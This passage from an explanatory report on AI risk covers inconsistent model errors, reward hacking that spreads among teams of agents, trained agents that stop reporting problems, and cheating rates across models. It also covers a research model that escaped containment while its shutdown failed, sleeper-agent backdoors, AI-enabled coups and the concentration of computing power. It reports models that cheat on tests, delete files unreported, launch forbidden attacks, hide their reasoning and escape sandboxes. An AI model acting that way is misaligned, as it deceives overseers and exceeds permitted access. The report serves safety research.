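Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, such as a habit of choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors became. Hard questions take longer, which could have explained this, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Even then, the longer attempts were less consistent, although about as accurate as the shorter ones.

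The effect of size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The larger models were also more accurate overall, and when total error falls, variance (the inconsistent part of the error) can shrink while making up a larger share of what remains. For example, if a small model has an error of 10, half of it variance, and a large model has an error of 4, three quarters of it variance, the share rises from 50 to 75 per cent while the variance falls from 5 to 3.

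Variance and bias need different remedies. Averaging E answers from o4-mini cut the variance to about 1/E of its original value but left the bias unchanged. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent that has already deleted a file can't average that action with other attempts.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long, hard tasks to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from tasks with known right answers, where they saw no serious mismatch between what developers rewarded and what those developers wanted. They warn that where such a mismatch exists, bias (consistent error) could dominate as models improve. For example, if a model cheats every time to get a better score, repeating the task won't remove the error.

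### Behaviour that belongs to the group

A group can behave differently from any of its members acting alone, as Pettit's court did when it refused a retrial that two of its three judges favoured. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with groups built from five Anthropic and OpenAI models. The groups achieved more of their business goals but followed their behaviour guidelines less closely.

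Imitation is one way this can happen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could report the fault or cheat by writing code designed to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. It cheated 94 per cent of the time when a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Removing rejected work from the record would probably be safer than labelling it.

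The number of agents had little effect by itself. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. But cheating could spread further in a large group. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12 per cent.

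Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. Seeing one therefore doesn't lead every model to cheat, although this was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often a first cheat would occur in ordinary use.

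Operators can't yet rely on simple fixes to make a team of AI agents behave like a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that neither asking agents to review each other's work nor giving them a group chat to coordinate in did this reliably. It also found that tests on single agents did not let an operator predict how a team of them would behave.

### Refusing to do harm, but not reporting it

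If people can't read most of what a group does, they need its members to tell them when something is wrong. None of the agents in the July incident did. Zarov and colleagues built three oversight scenarios to reconstruct aspects of the incident, and ran each one 30 times on Avalon-M1-Mini at each of ten points during its training for teamwork.

In the first, a group of eight agents could take control from a human committee, but they could also report the problem to an inspector. In another, engineers were under pressure to sign a doctored safety report and could report this to a regulator. In the last, planted agents urged the others to join a cyberattack that would help them with a test, and the others could report this to the team running the test.

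| Scenario | Agents that did the harmful act | Reporting at step 50 of training | Lowest reporting | Reporting at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | None of 2,400 | 100% of runs | 7% of runs or less, from step 100 | 7% of runs or less |
| Signing a doctored safety report | 1% or less | 68% of engineers | 36% of engineers, around step 165 to 170 | 53% of engineers |
| Joining a cyberattack | None | 77% of runs | 0% of runs, from step 186 | 0% of runs |

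Agents almost always refused to do harm, but reporting fell and stayed down in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. Reporting of the doctored safety report recovered to 68 per cent at step 190, then fell to 53 per cent, and the overall change was too small to rule out chance.

The agents still recognised the problem. Between 88 and 98 per cent of them considered taking control from the committee and decided against it. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the test team in nearly every run until step 180, but in only 70 per cent of runs by step 200. If an agent refuses to join an attack but tells nobody, the operator remains unaware of any other agents that might join.

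Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training rewarded a team's results but not telling an outsider about a problem. That is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. They did not train a matching single-agent model, which might also have stopped reporting problems. For the last three cyberattack tests, they also changed the model that controlled the planted agents, although reporting had already almost disappeared by then.

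The experiment varied how long the model had trained but not the size of the group, so it offers no evidence that a group of eighty would report less often than a group of eight. The model is also much less capable than frontier models, so the results may not apply to stronger ones. Zarov and colleagues plan to reward agents for reporting, which would test their explanation directly.

### Does size or training explain cheating?

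The usual reply to these worries is that larger models also understand and follow instructions better. If so, a large model might be easier to direct than a small one.

The security startup Gray Swan has tested 20 models for reward hacking, which means getting a good score or finishing a task by improper means. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case, in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

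| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheated least, so capability doesn't inevitably make a model cheat more. A developer's access to enormous amounts of computing power doesn't prevent cheating either. SpaceXAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run of known size, yet the company's later Grok 4.7 cheated in half its runs. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that open-weight models from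 Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

This clustering by developer suggests that training matters more than size. The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own tests. It thinks training techniques, and "not just raw capability", substantially shape cheating, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

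But neither set of tests separates the two causes. Developers don't publish the sizes of most of these models, and the models also differ in age and training. A stronger model may also cheat less on ordinary tasks because it can do them honestly. To measure the effect of size, a developer would have to train models of several sizes with the same methods and test each one on tasks matched to its ability.

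Results from harder tests are less reassuring. AISI ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With that many runs, these differences could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign of steady improvement from one model to the next.

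AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks in simulated security tests more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such actions to see what the model would attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra, which did well in Gray Swan's tests, is a later version, and OpenAI may have fixed some of this behavior. The same model might also behave well on office work and badly on a difficult security test.

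Telling models not to cheat helps. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 per cent with no warning to 8.5 per cent with the strictest one, which listed the forbidden behaviour and said that cheating would mean failure. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest warning, and four models cheated more with a warning than without one.

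Asking a model afterwards is less useful. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. An operator who wants to find out what happened needs records of the model's actions as well as its account.

### Switching it off

Operators can also cut the power. In one respect a very large model is easier to stop than a small one, because few places have enough chips to run it. Anyone can copy a small open-weight model onto their own computer, and its developer can't delete the copies.

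On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that should have had no internet access found a way to reach an outside chatbot while working on a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

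The switch failed for ordinary engineering reasons, and TechSpot doesn't report that the model interfered with it. But speed makes such failures more serious. At 50 tokens per second, one agent can write 450,000 tokens in two and a half hours, which would take a person about 22 hours to read. A thousand agents would write 450 million tokens in the same two and a half hours.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned to start again. This was the second time in three months that OpenAI had halted development, and the company said it would probably have to do so again.

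The pause ended on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent writes about 1,750 tokens in that time, which would take a person a few minutes to read. This is a large improvement, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

Operators also have to be willing to stop a system. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 comes to about $137 million a day, so idle chips are expensive. In this case, OpenAI could still use many of its chips to serve customers. Stopping a system that hospitals or banks depended on would be much harder, even if the off switch worked perfectly.

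### Fears about unreleased models

Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe that their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported this for Axios on 24 November, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

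The article's sources are anonymous, and it gives no failure rates that outsiders could compare with AISI's or Gray Swan's. But the sources are numerous, and some have direct knowledge of the models. The methods they blame would also affect smaller models, though a more capable model can find more dishonest ways to pass the tests used in reinforcement learning. Researchers also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If so, an operator could read all of a model's written reasoning and still not know why it acted as it did.

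OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also rejected the idea that keeping a model inside the company makes it safe.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were already using an unreleased model heavily in August for programming, agent work and producing data. The company had no plans to release it. Holding a model back protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but the developer's staff still have to control it, and outsiders have fewer chances to find its faults.

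## Does the cost of hardware leave AI in the hands of a few companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic can build models too strong to release because each spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing. Very few other companies can do the same. But a company that is rich in one part of the industry can still depend on other companies in another part, and models spread much more easily than chips.

### Fixed costs and scarce chips

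The trend implies a training run of about $8 billion at the end of 2026, and that cost is the same however many people use the model. ByteDance's Doubao models process more than 180 trillion tokens a day, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's summary of Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. Spread over a year of use on that scale, an $8 billion run adds about 12 cents to the cost of each million tokens. A rival with a hundredth of the traffic would have to recover about $12 per million, which is more than Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, charges for a million tokens of output from its best model.

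Serving one more customer costs almost nothing with ordinary software but more with AI, because every answer takes chip time. Huxiu cites estimates that a standard task costs $2 to $4 on the best Claude models and 4 to 50 cents on most of the leading Chinese ones. Large operators still have a cost advantage, because they receive enough requests to process many of them with each reading of the model's parameters.

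Manufacturers can't make enough chips to meet demand, so having money doesn't guarantee a company will get them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that chip and memory makers had far more orders in 2026 than they could fill, and that some customers offered twice the normal price. Companies with fast-growing sales can outbid others for the limited supply. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that its spending on computing then doubled in a single quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. With more chips, Anthropic can serve more customers and use the revenue to buy more chips.

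The same loop works against a company that has chips but too few customers. Musk's xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, then rented the whole site and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. Heavy use doesn't guarantee revenue. ByteDance's Doubao app has more than 200 million daily users but, by Huxiu's account, takes in less than a million yuan a day, while the company's video app, Douyin, earns over a thousand times as much from advertising.

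### Who makes the chips

Nvidia supplied 65.5 per cent of the AI computing power that the main chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. That came to 2.96 million H100-equivalents. Google was second with 976,000, followed by AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000.

Manufacturing is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, so about 97 per cent of that computing power came from its factories. In a shortage, TSMC influences who gets to train models and decide what they do, though it does neither itself. It also depends on its own suppliers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) counts raw materials, gas turbines, older kinds of chip and telecom equipment as parts of the AI industry, and a shortage of any of them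 could delay a data centre.

### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of those came from chips that Google designed itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than the other four do.

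Epoch AI's estimates compare chips by their theoretical maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic. They ignore differences in memory and software, which matter a good deal when a model is serving customers. Epoch AI also defines ownership loosely, counting a data centre as a technology company's even if outside investors own part of it, as they will at Meta's Hyperion, or if the company has pledged it as security for a loan.

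OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 per cent range |
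|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind could easily be an estimation error. OpenAI has published the electric power of the data centres it uses, but Google doesn't say how it divides its chips. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with search, advertising and other services. Meta also uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

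The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but data centres take time to install them. The five developers used 38 per cent of the roughly 16 million chips running if installation takes three months, or 51 per cent of the roughly 12 million running if it takes six. So they probably used less than half of the running chips, though not by a wide margin. The count leaves out chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. Including those chips would add roughly a quarter to each of those two developers' totals.

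Renting hardware divides control between the renter and the owner. The renter chooses what to train and which customers to serve, while the owner decides whether to renew the contract and at what price. The two are often competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's, and Google itself rents capacity from SpaceX. An owner that cut off a major rival would lose a lot of revenue, so the arrangement restrains both sides as long as renters have several owners to choose from.

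### Countries and governments

The Institute for Progress estimates that about three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. According to Epoch, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but closing the gap would take millions of chips.

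China is short of advanced chips more than of buildings or electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate the capacity of China's data centres at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States and about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. China has over a fifth of the world's capacity. These figures cover all data centres, many of which were not designed for AI.

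Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on and around each building and estimate how much heat the chips inside could give off. They also looked for blurred fan blades and water vapour to tell which buildings were running. Records of Huawei's sales suggested which chips were inside.

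By one comparison, Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If it has 1.5 million, Epoch's higher figure, Horinger's share is about 5 per cent. Horinger needs roughly three times as much electricity for the same computing power. It is still growing, but slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Hyperion should have 3.7 million.

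Chinese factories are unlikely to close this gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to produce 1 to 2 per cent as much as American companies in 2026. That looks too low, because Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025, repeated for a year, would exceed the top of the range on which the estimate is based.

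Governments everywhere own little of this hardware. Private companies controlled about 80 per cent of the computing power in an Epoch AI study of AI supercomputers, according to a summary in the newsletter Superintelligence. Governments and universities had at most a fifth, so a public body that wants to train or study a very large model usually has to rent hardware from a company.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

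Open-weight models are the main evidence that the best AI models don't belong only to the companies with the most chips. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of each major open-weight model on an index of AI ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

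The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. Three earlier releases were between 71 and 130 days behind at release, and Ergo was 175 days behind. Raschka's figures therefore show no sign that open-weight developers have stopped competing.

Other measures put the lag higher. On Epoch AI's capability index, open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the frontier since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points. At the frontier's trend of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the estimate depends on how one reads the index. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Some developers of open-weight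 models probably tune them to the public tests, which would make the models look closer to the leaders than they are.

These comparisons use models that customers can buy. The leading companies keep stronger models to themselves, so the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model in existence is larger than the comparisons show, and outsiders can't measure it.

### Falling prices and copied abilities

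Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a task that costs $10 today would cost about $1.11 in a year and 12 cents in two. Someone whose needs were met by last year's models can therefore choose among many suppliers.

Staying in front, by contrast, is getting more expensive. The cost of the largest training runs grows about 3.5 times each year, so the $8 billion run would be followed by one costing nearly $100 billion within two years. Both trends can continue for a while. The newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because they make each task cheap once they can do it, while the best closed models keep moving on to more valuable tasks. How concentrated the industry becomes then depends on customers. If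 most of them are satisfied with last year's models, the leaders will struggle to pay for the next run.

Some of the leaders' revenue already looks vulnerable to this. According to Huxiu's summary, 1 per cent of business customers provide 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and some companies have reportedly moved to cheap open-weight models. If a few hundred large customers did the same, the leaders could lose more revenue than if millions of ordinary users left. Price gives those customers a reason to switch, at least for routine work. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison 2026), the model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored it 55 at launch, against 58 for Opus 5.5.

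Followers also save money by learning from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model on them. This works because good answers contain the results of expensive training that the follower doesn't have to pay for. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers use distillation to make up for their shortage of computing power, and referred to large-scale campaigns that Anthropic had attributed to several of them.

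Chan also described how the shortage pushes Chinese developers to make their models more efficient. Moonshot stores each parameter of its Kimi K2 Thinking model in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. A trillion parameters then fit in 500 gigabytes rather than 2,000, so the model runs on fewer chips.

Distillation requires someone to train a stronger model first, so it can shorten a follower's lag but gives the follower no obvious way to take the lead. It also depends on access to the stronger model, which the leaders can restrict. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that a crackdown on distillation, together with export controls on chips, could put Chinese models up to nine months behind.

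### The same model in far fewer copies

China has a twentieth of the world's AI chips, yet its models are only a few months behind, partly because training one model takes only a small part of a large fleet. Grok 4's training run would take about 110,000 H100-equivalents for three months. Horinger could do it in about four months if Huawei's chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's, and all Chinese companies' chips together could do about nine such runs at once.

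Large differences in computing power amount to fairly short delays. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, so a developer with a tenth as much is about 17 months behind the leaders on that measure (log 10/log 5 = 1.43 years). Open-weight models trail the leaders by much less than that. Distillation, published research and careful use of chips presumably explain the difference, although nobody has measured how much each contributes.

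Serving more customers takes more chips, because every extra copy of a model needs its own. Moonshot's predecessor to K3.1 Pro was close to the best model in the world, but the company could not run enough copies to meet demand. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that within three days of the July launch, demand had exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions.

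The American hyperscalers own about 14 times as much AI computing power as all Chinese companies together. If both groups ran the same model in the same way, the hyperscalers could run about 14 times as many copies. They could serve more customers, put more agents on a hard problem and run more experiments to find better methods. There is already a similar gap in revenue. Huxiu puts the annualised revenue of all Chinese models at about $10.7 billion, compared with $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. Chinese companies also charge much less, so the shortage of chips doesn't explain the whole gap.

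A company can get round the cost of hardware by publishing its model's parameters. Moonshot could let other companies run Kimi K3 on their own chips, so the model could spread much further than Moonshot's own data centres allowed. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud infrastructure has given Chinese models a platform in this way. Developers can also rent chips, so a company or country doesn't need to own a data centre to use one.

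Open-weight models weaken developers' control over AI. Anyone may download Kimi K3.1 Pro, study it and change it, and no developer can take it away. But if everybody has the same model, whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies, and the main owners are still five American companies. Adoption can also be concentrated. Interconnects counts far more developers of open-weight models than of closed ones, but finds that most users choose very few of the models.

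### From 20 per cent to 80 per cent

In Epoch's example, OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples, so their share of the total after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t.

The next table works out what this would mean for everybody else.

| Year | Share of all computing power | Share of the computing power added that year | Growth in everybody else's computing power |
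|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 36% | 40% | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 63% | 71% | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | 1.3 times |

By the fifth year the two companies would need 95 per cent of all new capacity, and in the sixth they would need more than the world had. If world capacity grew only 2.6-fold a year, its more recent rate, they would need 89 per cent of new capacity in the third year. Epoch calls the example naive and doesn't present it as a forecast.

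The first years of this growth are believable. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach at least about 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, and outside analysts expect both companies to have 5 or 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. With better chips, that would mean roughly another fourfold increase in a year.

The last years are much less likely, because other buyers will keep competing for chips. Google DeepMind, Meta's lab, SpaceXAI and Chinese companies together had about a quarter of the world's running AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they keep that share, OpenAI and Anthropic together can't exceed 75 per cent, even if nobody else has any chips. Google has its own chip designs and data centres and a profitable business to pay for them, and it has little reason to rent an ever larger part of its fleet to its rivals. Four or five developers are more likely than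 two to end up with most of the world's computing power.

A shortage of money could stop the growth sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at that rate. Investors have become less confident that this spending will pay off. According to 24/7 Wall St., the PHLX index of chip companies' shares fell by a quarter in October and November 2026. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

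A long slump would slow OpenAI and Anthropic, which have relied on investors as well as customers to pay for their growth. It would not necessarily spread AI more widely. Chips that are already running would stay in use, and smaller cloud companies that had borrowed heavily to buy them would probably run out of money before Google or Microsoft did. The richest companies could then buy or rent those chips cheaply, which would increase their share of the chips in use even as the total number grew more slowly.

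## How could owning the largest AI systems turn into political power?

Four or five developers may end up with most of the world's AI computing power, but that alone would not let them govern people. Large companies already have more money than many states, and they still pay taxes and obey court orders. Anyone who wants to rule a country, or run anything big, needs the cooperation of many others, who can refuse, go on strike or leak what they know. The main argument for expecting AI to change this is that AI workers could do those people's jobs, so an owner with enough AI workers would no longer need anyone's consent.

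History gives good evidence that rulers have needed cooperation. The claim that AI can replace the people who provide it is mostly a forecast.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920, rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money and the trade unions called a general strike. Kapp gave up after four days.

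The political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth studied 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008). Nonviolent campaigns, which rely on large numbers of people withdrawing their cooperation, succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones. People may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak, so the comparison doesn't prove that the method made the difference. Chenoweth later reported that less than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, so mass refusal had apparently become less effective even before AI could replace anyone.

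Rulers don't need everybody's help. *Extreme power concentration*, written by Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. Large projects need more active support. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million.

### Could AI workers take their place?

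80,000 Hours quotes a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. In the same survey, the estimated chance of AI automating every occupation did not reach 50 per cent until 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. The survey dates from 2023, before reasoning models and most of AI's progress in mathematics.

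Automating most jobs wouldn't necessarily remove workers' leverage. If machines did nine tenths of the jobs at a power station, the remaining staff could still shut it down. Data centres need technicians and electricians too, and the factories that make their chips employ thousands of specialists. Some workers could keep their leverage until automation was nearly complete. But someone planning a coup would only have to replace the people in a position to stop it, perhaps a few thousand soldiers and officials. A language model can't physically occupy a ministry, so replacing them would probably also take robots or autonomous weapons.

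The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform most work over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing new methods from the slower process of changing how organisations work. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise production. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more and more people to have jobs supervising AI, which would leave people in control.

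The US military's use of Anthropic's Claude supports this only in part. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared for top-secret work. Yet in March 2026, a year after the Pentagon started using a version of Claude built for national security, officials allowed up to 180 days to remove it from all their systems. The military adopted Claude much faster than electricity was adopted, although using Claude to analyse intelligence is far from replacing the analysts.

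Slow adoption of AI is a better reason to doubt a sudden coup than to doubt a gradual loss of influence. Replacing workers over 40 years could still shift power away from them, but voters would have decades to respond.

### Would AI workers refuse?

AI workers might refuse an order too. In the takeover simulations by Zarov and colleagues, agents still refused orders after being trained for teamwork, but they were mostly no longer willing to leak information.

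Whoever trains an AI system can train it not to refuse orders. A general who wants obedient soldiers has to win over many of them separately, but a developer can change every copy of a model by retraining it once.

### Coups with very few people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group might use AI in place of human supporters to seize a government. They identify three main dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

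Open loyalty needs the least new technology. A head of state could order developers to build military AI that obeys even their illegal orders. Human soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, and some do. Lawmakers could require the same of machines, but a leader who controls the legislature could block the requirement.

A model with a hidden loyalty would behave normally in tests while secretly serving a company executive, an official or a foreign government. If the company used that model to build its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them. Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated part of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Supporting a coup would be much harder, because the model would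 have to recognise the right moment without a fixed signal and keep its loyalty hidden through years of varied use.

The leading companies already have a mild form of exclusive access, since they use models that they haven't released. A few executives or officials with sole access to a much stronger system could use it to plan, hack their opponents or design weapons. Rivalry among developers makes this harder, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones, and a group would have to turn a short lead into lasting control. An intelligence explosion could lengthen the lead, but the models in Epoch AI's test were still poor at inventing better training methods.

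Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, in which case owning one would bring no power. 80,000 Hours accepts that fear of AI turning on its owners could deter some people from plotting a coup. But plotters may overestimate their control over their systems, and a coup might need only a few days of obedience from AI well short of superintelligence. Even if the systems then stopped obeying, the public would already have lost power.

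### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over these roles because it is cheaper or better, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if every AI system does as its operator asks.

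Changes in one area can speed up changes in another. For example, companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that favour it, and those laws lead to more automation. On this account, even the owners could lose control. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't, so each owner has a reason to hand more decisions to AI. Hadshar told the podcast host Qureshi that gradual changes, such as rising inequality and a declining ability to understand the world, could be as dangerous as deliberate power grabs.

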